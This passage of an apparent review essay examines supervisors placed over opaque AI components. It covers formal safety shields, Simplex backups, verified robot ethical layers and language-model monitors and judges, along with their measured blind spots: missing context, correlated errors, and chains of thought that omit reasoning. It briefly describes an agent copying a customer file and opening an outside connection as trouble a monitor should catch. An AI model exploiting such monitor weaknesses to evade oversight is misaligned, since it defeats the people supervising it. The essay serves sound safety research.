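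This is probably the most useful idea in the posts. The network contributes guesses, and people can test a guess without understanding how the network arrived at it. By the time a finding can control treatment automatically, it has become a rule that a doctor can read. The chat monitor that Dyoub and colleagues built had no such review for the rules it learned. The drawback is that the finding can't help patients during those six months unless the system acts on unconfirmed patterns, which brings back the original problem.

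In *Architecting Trust*, Ivliev describes G-CCACS as a conceptual reference architecture that is still "awaiting crucial implementation and empirical validation". A further proposal, *Adaptive Composable Cognitive Core Unit (ACCCU)*, combines four specialised copies of CCACS into a larger unit, which he calls a "conceptual mirage".

### What the forum readers asked

A reader of *The CCACS Concept* asked what the core would contain and whether the system could work beyond trivial examples. The reader added that people's explanations of the real world, and even of their own motives, are mostly invented "just so" stories. An AI system might likewise give a plausible argument unrelated to how it reached its conclusion.

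Ivliev first replied, "I really don't know," then outlined a research programme modelled on chemistry. Researchers would identify elementary thinking tools, work out how they combine, and try the combinations on toy problems. He estimated that the first catalogue would take thousands of researcher-hours. The reader had mentioned Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge in development since the 1980s, with about 30 million rules. Cyc's history suggests that a core broad enough for medicine or law would take far longer than a first catalogue.

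Ivliev later gave a point-by-point answer based on G-CCACS. It specified that the core would run G1 rules. To prevent invented explanations, the system would log each finding's path through the layers. A "concept gate" would also require a network to express its output in terms people understand before any higher layer could use it.

The gate would help in the dosing case. If the network had to output "kidney function: poor" and a readable rule then calculated the dose, the doctor could compare that output with the blood test. The log would help less because it would show that the network produced the output at 10:02 and which rule used it, but not why the network produced it.

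A reader of *How to build AI you can actually Trust* made the same objection, writing that the system would record each layer's output but people would still have "no idea" how the layer arrived at it or where the thresholds came from. Ivliev answered that the design provides "structured accountability", with points at which the system blocks or escalates a finding. That fairly describes the design's aim, and a hospital can benefit from knowing which layer failed. But he also wrote that thresholds such as 0.7 came from the logic of emergency triage, although his own post says that real triage doesn't use fixed confidence percentages.

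Under a third post, a commenter liked the aims but couldn't work out the mechanism at a "gears level". Ivliev replied in *Navigating AI Safety* that his long paper on G-CCACS was "naive/amateur" and that his view had changed. He now thought that institutions racing to build AI would reject even a good technical design, and that concentrating on such designs before confronting that problem was dangerously naive. His change of mind doesn't refute the architecture, but the project has lost its main advocate before anyone has built a first version.

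### A monitor for the agent's framing

An agent can have its facts right and still apply them within the wrong frame. For example, a trading program may read every price correctly but rely on relationships that held only in a calmer market. *Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026) calls this schema mismatch and proposes a separate monitor to detect it. The preprint, by an independent researcher, describes a concept without experimental results.

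A schema, in this design, is a written description of how the agent should interpret its task. It has five parts: S = (V, E, G, A, M). A schema for the dosing system might look like this, with invented entries:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V, variable space | What the agent observes | Age, weight, kidney value, other medicines |
| E, expectation model | What it should expect to see next | The level of the drug in the blood after six hours |
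| G, validity conditions | When the schema applies | The patient is an adult and the kidney test is less than 48 hours old |
| A, axioms | Limits that always hold | No dose above the legal maximum |
| M, metadata | Version, origin, dates and alternatives | Based on the 2024 guideline; a schema for dialysis patients is available |

The agent works within the active schema while the monitor checks whether that schema still applies. A library stores alternative schemas that people have approved, and a calibration layer holds records of normal behaviour for comparison. The intervention logic sets how much autonomy the agent has. It can leave the agent alone, put it in a warning mode with reduced confidence, require human approval for consequential actions, or suspend autonomous action. A journal records what triggered each change.

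In the dosing case, a week-old kidney test violates a condition in G. The monitor can establish that the schema no longer applies without evaluating the 80 mg dose, and it then looks for another schema in the library. A candidate is tried in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where it must satisfy its own validity conditions and perform well enough on the task. If no schema passes, the agent loses autonomy and a person takes over. This default is safer than that of SOFAI's grid module, which fell back on the fast answer.

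### Gradual signs and separate vetoes

Some mismatches develop without violating any written condition. To detect them, the monitor computes an Epi-Score from seven measurements:

Se(t) = w₁·norm(d₁) + w₂·norm(d₂) + … + w₇·norm(d₇)

Here each d is a sign of mismatch at time t, norm compares it with normal behaviour, and the weights w add up to 1. Four of the signs concern the situation: its distance from the cases the schema was written for, unfamiliar vocabulary, a gradual change of context, and closeness to the limits in G. The other three concern the agent's work: weak reasoning, a poor match between the question and the answer, and answers that vary when the agent repeats the task.

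The monitor compares the score with a threshold and also keeps a running total of small excesses:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + Se(t) − μ₀ − k)

In this formula, μ₀ is the normal score and k is a tolerance. If μ₀ is 0.20, k is 0.05 and the score stays at 0.30, the total grows by 0.05 at each check. After 20 checks it reaches 1, although no single score looked alarming. The monitor may recalculate μ₀ only after a formal review or an approved schema change. Otherwise, it could gradually treat the drift as normal.

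The sum excludes outdated information, violated conditions in G and broken axioms, because normal values in the other terms could hide a decisive fault. If outdated information were one of seven equally weighted terms and had the maximum value of 1 while the other six stood at 0.1, the score would be only about 0.23. Wetzk instead gives each of these findings its own route to the intervention logic. A broken axiom blocks the action or refers it to a person, and a violated condition starts the search for another schema. Proof that newer information has replaced something the agent used triggers at least the warning mode.

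The preprint illustrates the last route with a clinical assistant. A doctor asks whether a drug suits a patient with heart failure and depression, and the assistant relies on a guideline written before experts added a relevant warning against the drug. The answer is fluent and consistent, so the Epi-Score stays normal. The monitor detects the newer guideline and activates the warning mode, so the assistant answers less confidently and notes that its information may be out of date.

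That response seems too weak, because a doctor who reads "this may be out of date" beside a confident-sounding recommendation might still prescribe the drug. It also appears to contradict Wetzk's own rule, which says that outdated information invalidates the schema if it meets any one of several criteria, such as being relevant to the action. A missing warning against the drug is clearly relevant to whether the patient should take it. The monitor should therefore look for a schema with the current guideline or hand the question to a person.

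### Why a separate monitor might see more

A monitor also needs a view of the world, so it wouldn't obviously do better than the agent. Wetzk gives two main reasons why it should, but claims no formal result of his own.

Some conditions are easier to check than the answer. A program can test the n conditions in G one by one, in time proportional to n. It can check in milliseconds whether a kidney test is less than 48 hours old, while the doctor may not know for days whether 40 mg was right. But the program only establishes that the written conditions hold. If a patient has lost so much muscle that the blood test overstates her kidney function, and no condition covers this, the schema passes and the dose may still be too high.

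The other reason is that the monitor can consult sources outside the agent, such as a register of current guidelines or data from comparable systems. An ideal detector can't do worse with more information, because it can always ignore the addition, but real detectors sometimes do worse when the new signals are noisy or poorly calibrated. Wetzk therefore treats the monitor's actual advantage as something to measure.

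This second argument supports using outside information more than it supports having a separate monitor. A hospital could connect the dosing agent directly to the register of guidelines. A separate monitor might still be better, since the agent might misread the register or fail to consult it, but that is a different argument. Wetzk plans to compare the monitor with the agent's self-criticism, with a language model acting as judge, and with the same monitor without its outside signals. None of these comparisons gives the outside signals to the agent, so they would not show how much is gained by keeping the monitor separate.

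Wetzk also draws on the mathematics of changepoint detection, which studies how quickly an observer can notice that a stream of data has changed. Classical results guarantee fast detection for a given rate of false alarms if the observer knows what the data look like before and after the change, the two differ, and successive observations are independent. Wetzk says that these assumptions would have to be checked in each field of use. For example, a hospital might know what normal prescribing looks like, but it can't know what every future mistake will look like.

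The framework also covers only what someone has written down. It doesn't try to reconstruct the frame in a network's weights, and Wetzk excludes systems whose frame nobody can make explicit. The dosing schema might therefore list kidney function as relevant even though it doesn't affect the network's output. For language-model agents, the monitor would also measure distance with learned representations of text and detect closeness to a limit with a trained classifier, so the readable formula would combine numbers from black boxes.

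Studies cited by Wetzk show that outdated information is a real problem. Yadav (2026) found that systems which look up stored information before answering returned superseded values in 15 to 40 percent of cases when they had to give an answer. A separate program with fixed rules for replacing old values reduced the rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence for one narrow check, but little evidence about the Epi-Score or switching schemas.

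Wetzk sets out eight testable predictions and a cautious order for testing them. The monitor would first run silently and record the alarms it would have raised, beginning with an agent whose documents deliberately mix old and current versions. It could issue warnings or require approval only later, and could choose among approved schemas only in the last stage. He also quotes the objection that adding safeguards makes a system more complex and creates new ways to fail. The silent stage would reveal false alarms and missed cases before the monitor could delay anyone's treatment.

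### The three designs compared

The designs differ most in how far the top layer may change itself. At tier 4, Lewis and Sarkadi's layer can rewrite the models it uses to judge the agent. In CCACS, a pattern must pass several grades of validation before it can become a rule in the core. Epi-Logic lets the system adjust a schema's numbers, but limits how much they can change in total before the system must validate the schema again. In the planned trials, people approve every new schema. Such limits slow adaptation, but they give an auditor a fixed version to inspect.

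| | Lewis and Sarkadi's agent | CCACS and G-CCACS | Epi-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the top layer reads | Sensor data, intended actions, goals, and models of itself and others | The task, the reasoning, the draft answer, confidence scores and ethical rules | The written schema, the agent's behaviour and outside data |
| What it may do | Block actions, change the critic's goals, propose alternatives | Ask questions, block, halt, hand over to a person | Warn, require approval, suspend the agent, switch to an approved schema |
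| Whether it learns | Yes, from tier 2 upwards | Validated patterns can become rules in the core | It recalibrates its measurements and adjusts schemas within limits |
| What evidence exists | Robot consequence engines and a simple governor in a foraging simulation; no test of the whole design | Hypothetical examples only | No test of the framework; outside studies of outdated information |

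## What can be proved when the components underneath are opaque?

The fully reflective designs give the top layer many abilities, and each one adds something that people have to check. Researchers in control engineering and formal verification instead keep the supervisor small enough to prove things about it, and they assume nothing about the component below. The proof allows for any action the component might propose at any moment, so it holds whether the component is well trained, badly trained or sabotaged. The strongest case for placing a supervisor over an opaque component is that nobody has to understand the component for the proof to hold.

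### The safe set

A state describes everything that matters to safety at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Designers first mark some states as unsafe. The supervisor must avoid these states and also every state in which an accident has become unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

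The safe set, W, is the largest set of safe states in which each state has at least one action whose possible successor states are all in W. If the surroundings could respond to that action in three ways, all three must lead to a state in W.

The definition refers to itself, but a computer can still find W when the number of states is finite. The program starts with all the safe states and removes each one where every action could lead outside the set. Those removals may leave other states without an action guaranteed to stay in the set, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes.

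A shield is a supervisor that enforces W by allowing action a in state s only if every possible successor of s under a is in W. If the proposed action fails this test, the shield substitutes one that passes. Such an action always exists by the definition of W.

### A cart and a wall

In an invented example, a cart runs along a track towards a wall. At each step, a neural network changes the cart's speed v by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. The speed can't fall below 0. Positions up to 10 are safe, and the wall is just past 10.

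A cart that brakes as hard as it can from speed v will still travel (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1, which equals v(v−1)/2. A state is therefore in W if

position + v(v−1)/2 ≤ 10

Suppose the cart is at position 5 with speed 3. The sum is 8, so the cart is inside W. The shield compares the three actions:

| Change of speed | New speed | New position | New sum | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Allow |
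| 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 | Block |
| +1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | Block |

All three moves end short of the wall, so a supervisor that checked only one step ahead would permit any of them. But from position 9 with speed 4, even braking takes the cart to 12. Of the three moves, the shield allows only braking, which brings the cart to position 7 with speed 2. There, the network can either brake or hold the cart's speed.

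### The theorem and its conditions

The cart never hits the wall, whatever the network proposes, if four conditions hold:

1. The model is correct, meaning that it includes every successor that can really occur.
2. The shield reads the current state correctly.
3. The system starts inside W.
4. The shield intervenes before the proposed action takes effect.

The system starts in W, and at every step the shield allows only actions whose possible successor states are all in W, so the next state is also in W. Since W contains only safe states, the system never reaches an unsafe one.

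Each condition can fail in practice. Suppose the sensor reads 5 when the cart is really at 8, still with speed 3. The shield brakes, and the cart moves to 10 with speed 2. It brakes again, and the cart reaches 11. A cart at 8 with speed 3 has a sum of 11 and is already outside W, so no action could have saved it. The cart also ends up there if a wet floor cancels the brakes for one step or a braking command arrives one step late, because it then moves from 5 to 8 with its speed still 3.

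Designers can protect the cart against sensor errors up to a known size. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 3 positions, the shield can add 3 to every reading before it applies the rule. A cart with an accurate sensor would then never go past position 7, even though it could safely go farther. The guarantee also holds only if the error never exceeds 3, which engineers may find hard to justify when the sensor's software is itself a neural network.

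### A trusted controller in reserve

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, a practical design related to the shield. A complex controller normally runs the machine and may contain undiscovered faults. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A small switching program monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller had a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

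A shield needs the whole of W, whereas Simplex needs only the recovery region of one known controller, which is often easier to calculate but may be smaller than W. For the cart, the simple controller would brake until the cart stopped, and its recovery region would be exactly W because nothing stops the cart sooner. But if the handover takes one step, during which the cart keeps its speed, the region shrinks to the states in which position + v(v+1)/2 is at most 10. At position 5 with speed 3, that sum is 11, so switching there would be too late.

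Simplex also requires a simple controller that can do the job safely, though not necessarily well. A pilot can land using the backup's simpler control laws. The hospital has no simple program that can safely treat any patient whenever the dosing network goes wrong, so its fallback is a doctor.

### Shields around learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent needs a shield because it learns by trial and error and will try dangerous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the agent's surroundings can respond. The specification is written in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "in the next step".

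The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum rate would add 6 litres. The program derived the 93-litre limit itself by treating the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move.

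A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that both kinds of shield enforce the specification and interfere as little as possible. Minimal interference here means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

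In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of the run. In another experiment, a network played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images alone, and the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The score was about the same with and without the shield.

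The Seaquest shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, not from the screen images. This makes the result less impressive than it may seem, because the experiment assumed a correct reading of the state, which would be the hardest condition to meet on a real submarine.

The shield also has to stay on after training. If the agent receives the normal reward whenever the shield corrects it, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe actions. Even if it receives a penalty instead, nothing guarantees that it will act safely without the shield, so removing the shield after training could cause an accident.

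The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, not on the size of the learned component. The tank's game had 602 states, and solving it took less than a second. But the number of states multiplies when parts interact, so three such tanks that had to share one model could need up to 602³ states, or about 218 million. A good abstraction avoids this by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, and someone has to judge what is irrelevant.

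### When some risk is unavoidable

On a permanently wet floor, the cart's brakes might fail at any step. A long enough series of failures would carry any moving cart into the wall, so W would contain only carts that stand still. The shield would uphold the guarantee by never letting a cart start, which would make the cart useless.

The natural remedy is to tolerate a small probability of an accident, but this weakens what can be proved. A classical shield, which tolerates no risk, is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with an agent that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that when the tolerated probability is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can have both properties in every Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to its possible successor states with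 fixed probabilities.

The proof uses a model with five states, illustrated here with a robot. A coin toss sends the robot into one of two corridors, and in each it can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash may be at most 0.5. The robot meets this limit if it takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whichever one it is, but it always crashes if it takes the shortcut in both.

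The robot is in corridor 1, about to take the shortcut. If the shield blocks it, the shield may be interfering with a robot that would have been careful in corridor 2. If the shield allows the shortcut, it must block the one in corridor 2, and so interferes with a robot that would have been careful in corridor 1. The right decision depends on what the robot would have done in the corridor it didn't enter. Opacity is therefore a problem again. The classical theorem needed no information about the component, but a perfect decision here would require predicting its behavior.

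A common practical method, the δ-shield, judges each step by how much it raises the risk above the lowest achievable level. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. In one of their examples, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, and the agent can twice take an action that adds a further 10 percent chance of disaster. Each action, considered alone, raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A δ-shield that allows any step that at most doubles the risk therefore permits both actions, and the total risk becomes 0.271.

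One of the group's alternatives, a pessimistic shield, assumes that the agent would behave as dangerously as possible on every path not taken. It is always safe, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Another, an optimistic shield, assumes the safest behaviour on those paths. It allows every safe agent but can also let unsafe ones through, and in the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

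A third kind starts with only the safest actions and adds choices from a log of what the agent has tried, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. This shield is safe throughout and, in the group's tests, was much more permissive than the other safe ones. But it may need a very large log, and the order of the entries matters, because a useless risky choice can use up the allowed risk before a useful one appears. The shield can also add choices only after a run has ended. If it could add a shortcut during the first run, it would approve the one in whichever corridor the coin had picked, and the robot would be certain to crash.

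### When people don't know the probabilities

Probabilistic shields usually require exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from earlier runs or a simulator. For each action, the method computes a range of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values in those ranges.

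Using the range instead of a single estimate can change whether the shield lets the cart run. Suppose the cart's brakes failed in 2 of 100 trials and the limit is a failure rate of 5 percent. The single estimate is 2 percent, so a shield that relied on it would let the cart run. But a 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 7 percent, so the robust shield would block it. After 200 failures in 10,000 trials, the interval would end at about 2.3 percent, and the robust shield would let the cart run. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, a leading method that used single estimates sometimes violated the safety limit. Their shields stayed within it, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

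They also prove that, within the estimated model, their shield allows every safe way of behaving and no unsafe one. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because in this approach the agent has to declare its risks in advance. It starts with a budget equal to the tolerated probability and divides it among the possible next states. In the corridor story, the robot could assign a budget of 1 to corridor 1 and 0 to corridor 2, for an average of 0.5. The shield would then let it take the shortcut in corridor 1 and block the one in corridor 2.

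The shield works even if the robot wouldn't keep to its declared budget, because the shield enforces it. But the robot does have to produce budgets, so engineers can't simply attach this shield to a finished black box as they can a classical one. The guarantee is also statistical. It holds with the chosen confidence, and only while the surroundings behave as they did when the samples were taken. For example, brake tests on a dry floor are of little use for predicting how the robot will brake on a wet one.

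### Checking the consequence engine

Shields deal with one boundary between safe and unsafe. A supervisor that ranks outcomes, such as the consequence engine that simulates each of a robot's actions, needs a different kind of proof. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking, in which a program tests whether a given property holds in every possible run of a system.

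They had to rebuild the engine in a language that their model checker could handle, so their results apply to the new version, not to the software that ran on Winfield's robots. They also replaced the physical arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two simulated people had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

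The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. The group therefore proved a narrower property, that a person in danger did not fall if the robot had a safe path to them. A second tool calculated that the first person never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 0.72. The robot's first move was always to the same far corner, which left the second person out of reach. Dennis and colleagues noted that these figures differed greatly from those of the physical experiments, mainly because the grid was so crude.

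They then checked the engine without any grid. The test supplied four actions and gave each any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the person collides or the robot collides. The checker tried all the combinations and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to make the person fall only if every other action is too. It also proved that the engine selects an action predicted to make the robot fall only if every other action is predicted to make the robot fall, the person fall or the person collide.

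These proofs show that the engine applies its priorities correctly to the predictions it receives, but not that the predictions or priorities are right. The engine also considers one action at a time, so it may choose an action that leaves only bad options for the next step. For example, an engine that simulated only one step of the cart would rate acceleration from position 5 as safe.

### A verified ethical layer

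In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a layer designed from the start for verification. It extends the Ethical Layer that Vanderelst and Winfield tested on small humanoid robots. A simulator predicts the result of each task the robot could do. If every task would leave a person in danger, a planner proposes new ones, such as intercepting the person. A decision module selects a task, and a recorder logs the data and reasoning for later inspection.

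The decision module is a belief-desire-intention reasoner. Such programs store beliefs (data about the world that may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals they are pursuing now). Explicit rules connect them. This module needed only beliefs and rules.

Vanderelst and Winfield's version combined all the predictions into one score, which was hard for people to interpret and for a model checker to explore. Bremner and colleagues compare tasks in a fixed order instead. The module first compares how close each task would bring the person to danger, then how far it would leave the robot from the place it was ordered to go, and then how close it would bring the robot to danger. It moves to the next measure only if two tasks are equally acceptable on the current one. In most of the experiments, tasks counted as equally safe for the person if they kept the person more than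 1.5 metres from the danger. With this order, a risk to the robot can't outweigh a serious risk to the person.

The group verified four properties:

- **Human safety:** if the selected task puts the person in significant danger, the alternative would put the person in greater danger.
- **Obedience:** if the selected task leaves the robot further from its ordered destination than the alternative, the alternative would put the person in more danger.
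- **Self-preservation:** if the selected task puts the robot in more danger than the alternative, the alternative would either be worse for the person or leave the robot further from its ordered destination.
- **Decision:** the module eventually selects one of the tasks.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each of the first three checks took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the program after a week without a result. At first, the model had allowed any combination of comparison results, including circular ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. A circular result leaves no best task, so the module selects nothing, and the decision property therefore failed at once.

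The researchers assumed that the comparisons were consistent, which excludes such circles. This assumption is reasonable for distances in physical space, and they gave informal proofs of it. The smaller problem still had about 1.7 million states, and each property took roughly three days to verify on a desktop computer. In the experiments, the robot sometimes compared five tasks, more than the model checker had covered. A short proof by hand could probably cover these larger cases, since any consistent ranking without ties has a top item, however long it is.

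Someone also has to check that each formula expresses the intended property. The paper defines its comparison symbol as "is preferable to", so the printed formula for human safety requires that the selected task not be better for the person than the alternative. The accompanying text gives the sensible meaning, and the check would have failed on the printed version, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, not in the one that was checked. A wrong formula that passed would be more dangerous, because people could mistake its proof for a proof of the intended property.

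The proof covers only the decision module. During the rescue experiment, the simulator misjudged walking times, and the robot met the stand-in from the side instead of on its path. The rescue still succeeded because the layer made a new plan about once a second. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, and claim only that it will act for the right reasons, given the information it has. They also point to a method for monitoring the assumptions while the robot runs, so that the system can react to situations the proof doesn't cover.

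### Harm without a formula

All these proofs begin with an exact description of what must not happen, such as the cart's position going above 10. Some dangers in medicine can be described similarly. Suppose the safe limit in the invented dosing case is 100 mg of the drug in the body, and the woman's kidneys remove at least 20 percent between doses. A shield would allow a first dose of 80 mg. Up to 64 mg could remain by the next dose, so the shield would block another 80 mg and allow at most 36 mg. It could guarantee that the amount in her body never exceeded the limit, whatever the network proposed.

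That guarantee covers only the amount of drug in her body, but the hospital wants to prevent harm. The proof assumes that 100 mg is safe for this woman, which is a medical judgement. Giving her no drug would also satisfy the rule indefinitely, but the infection would kill her. Designers could add a minimum of 30 mg, just as the water tank must not run dry. But if her kidneys might remove up to 80 percent of the drug between doses, 100 mg could fall to 20 mg, and no dose would satisfy both limits. W would then be empty, and the shield could offer no guarantee.

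Many harms don't have even an approximate measure of this kind. Bremner and colleagues mention privacy, dignity and free will as concerns for robots in homes and hospitals, but their method needs a numerical score for everything it compares. Engineers can measure a person's distance from a dangerous object, but they have no agreed unit for the loss of dignity when a robot enters a bathroom to check on someone. The same entry might be an intrusion one day and a rescue the next, and the language Dennis and colleagues built for their engine gave no way to judge an outcome differently in different contexts.

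Shields are even harder to build for text. To keep a chatbot from misleading people, a designer would need a list of the states in which someone has been misled and a model of how each possible sentence changes what a reader believes, and neither exists. A designer could instead train a classifier to label harmful replies and build the shield on its labels. The theorem would still apply, but it would guarantee only that the system avoids what the classifier labels as harmful, so the shield would let through any form of manipulation the classifier failed to recognise.

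Proofs can still cover the parts of such a system that have exact definitions. A chatbot that runs software tools can have provable limits on how much money it spends, which files it deletes and which addresses it contacts, even though nobody can define exactly what makes an answer misleading. As with the wall in the cart example, a program can check these limits without judging what the chatbot means.

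## What changes when the supervisor is itself a language model?

Many designers use a language model as the supervisor when they can't define harm precisely enough for a shield. The model can judge open-ended text and plans using an instruction such as "stop any reply that gives a diagnosis". A person can write that instruction in a minute, and the model can apply it to replies nobody anticipated.

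Suppose the 74-year-old woman's record contains no kidney test, but a nurse has typed into the notes that the patient has hardly passed urine since yesterday. None of the rules process that note, but a language model that reads the whole record could connect it with failing kidneys and page the doctor before the 80 mg order reaches the pharmacy.

Another attraction of a language-model supervisor is speed. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that experts needed substantial effort to mark the errors in a few thousand model outputs, a volume that a working system can produce in seconds.

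Anyone can read the supervisor's instruction, but a trained network applies it, so, unlike with the dose ceiling, people can't work out in advance which replies it will stop. They have to measure how many bad replies it catches and how many good ones it flags.

### Four common forms

The simplest form of supervisor is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It checks the user's message before the main model receives it, and the main model's reply before the user sees it. It gives each one a score, usually without a reason. The score might be the probability that the text encourages self-harm, and a program blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

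A judge is a second language model that checks a draft reply against written principles. It receives the principles, the user's request and the draft, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. A program then releases the reply, sends it back for revision or hands the case to a person. Staff can change the principles without retraining anything. The explanation helps a reviewer find the problem, but it is generated text, not a record of how the judge reached its verdict.

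Some supervisors monitor all the steps of an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. The agent leaves a log of commands and results, and often a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts. The supervisor reads this material for trouble that no single step would reveal, such as copying a customer file and then opening a connection to an unknown address. The story-reading program Meta-AQUA also gave its supervisor a record of its reasoning, but that record listed the program's actual decisions, whereas a chain of thought may leave out important parts of the model's reasoning.

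In the last form, a single model reviews its own work. It writes an answer, criticises that answer when prompted, and then writes a revised version. Self-review is easy to add, but the model has the same training and the same gaps when it reviews the answer as when it wrote it.

### An ethics supervisor in a wellness app

*Copewell* (Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng, 2026) describes a mental wellness app with several AI agents and a separate supervising agent. The app estimates how pleasant and energetic each user's current state is from their mood reports, body data such as sleep and heart rate, and calendar. It then routes the user to one of four agents. For example, an anxious or angry user gets the Stabilising Agent, and a tired, low one gets the Motivator Agent.

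The Ethics Supervisor monitors every conversation. It flags replies that imply a clinical claim and redirects conversations that drift towards a diagnosis. When it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it overrides all four agents. The app then sends a crisis reply with fixed elements, first acknowledging what the user said and then listing emergency services for their country. If the app can't infer the country, it asks, and if the country is still unclear, it gives a global directory.

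The designers kept a language model from writing the crisis reply because they considered consistency more important than fluency there. This division of labour is sensible because nobody can define exactly when a conversation has become dangerous, so a black box decides that, while people can check what the app will then send. They still can't predict every conversation that will trigger the reply.

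Yenikent and colleagues call their paper a design study. Ten early users and a small group of practitioners gave informal feedback. The team also ran an internal safety test of 50 cases, 20 on medical advice and 30 on possible crises. They report that the app refused every improper medical request, detected all 30 crises and never escalated without good reason.

Those results don't fit the team's error analysis, which found that the app tended to treat frustrated exaggeration as a crisis. The team had included such exaggerations among the 30 crisis cases to test for false alarms, so the score of 30 out of 30 can't mean that the app flagged 30 real crises. Even if it had, 30 cases are too few to rule out a true miss rate of almost 10 percent. The team also didn't compare the app with a single agent that had the same instructions, so the test can't show whether a separate supervisor helps.

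### What the judge needs to read

A capable judge can still fail if it lacks the relevant facts. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

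Kumar and colleagues measured this effect on seven public datasets, changing only what the judge received. For one dataset, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. Although the most expensive of the three judges cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, the best judge scored 0.587 without the source text, and the worst scored 0.775 with it.

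Even a score of 0.775 would mean many false alarms where errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and a judge flags 78 percent of the faulty answers and passes 78 percent of the sound ones. It would catch 39 of the faulty answers but also flag 209 sound ones, so about five in six of its warnings would be false.

When the judge saw only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, it still found 98 percent of the errors that it found with the full text. For the hospital, this makes the judge's results depend partly on the program that selects the material, because the judge can't use the nurse's sentence if that program leaves it out.

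Poor feedback can also make a system worse. In one experiment, a model wrote text to meet stated constraints, and its first drafts met 84 percent of them. After revising on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task, it met only 70 percent. When the model was instead told only to revise, it met 87 percent, and when it was given an exact list of the failed constraints, it met 90 percent. Judges in practice usually see the user's request, but a judge that saw the request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. In the hospital, a reviewer without the kidney test could likewise advise raising a correct dose of 40 mg.

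The researchers work for the company Hosho and recorded their predictions privately before the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, so the measured effects are better supported than the theory.

A language model was sometimes unnecessary. A small program that only checks whether one statement follows from another found 92.7 percent of the errors in text based on a source, while the language-model judge found 91.5 percent. The program also raised a quarter fewer false alarms, but it did little better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source.

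### Different models, similar mistakes

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so a supervisor may miss the first model's errors even if designers choose one from another company, as they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this agreement on multiple-choice questions, using more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

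Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. Both leaderboards use questions from the MMLU test, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an estimate that about 6.7 percent of the test's official answers are wrong. When two accurate models both give the true answer to such a question, they are counted as sharing a mistake. Faulty keys can't easily explain the whole gap, though, and Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated job applicants.

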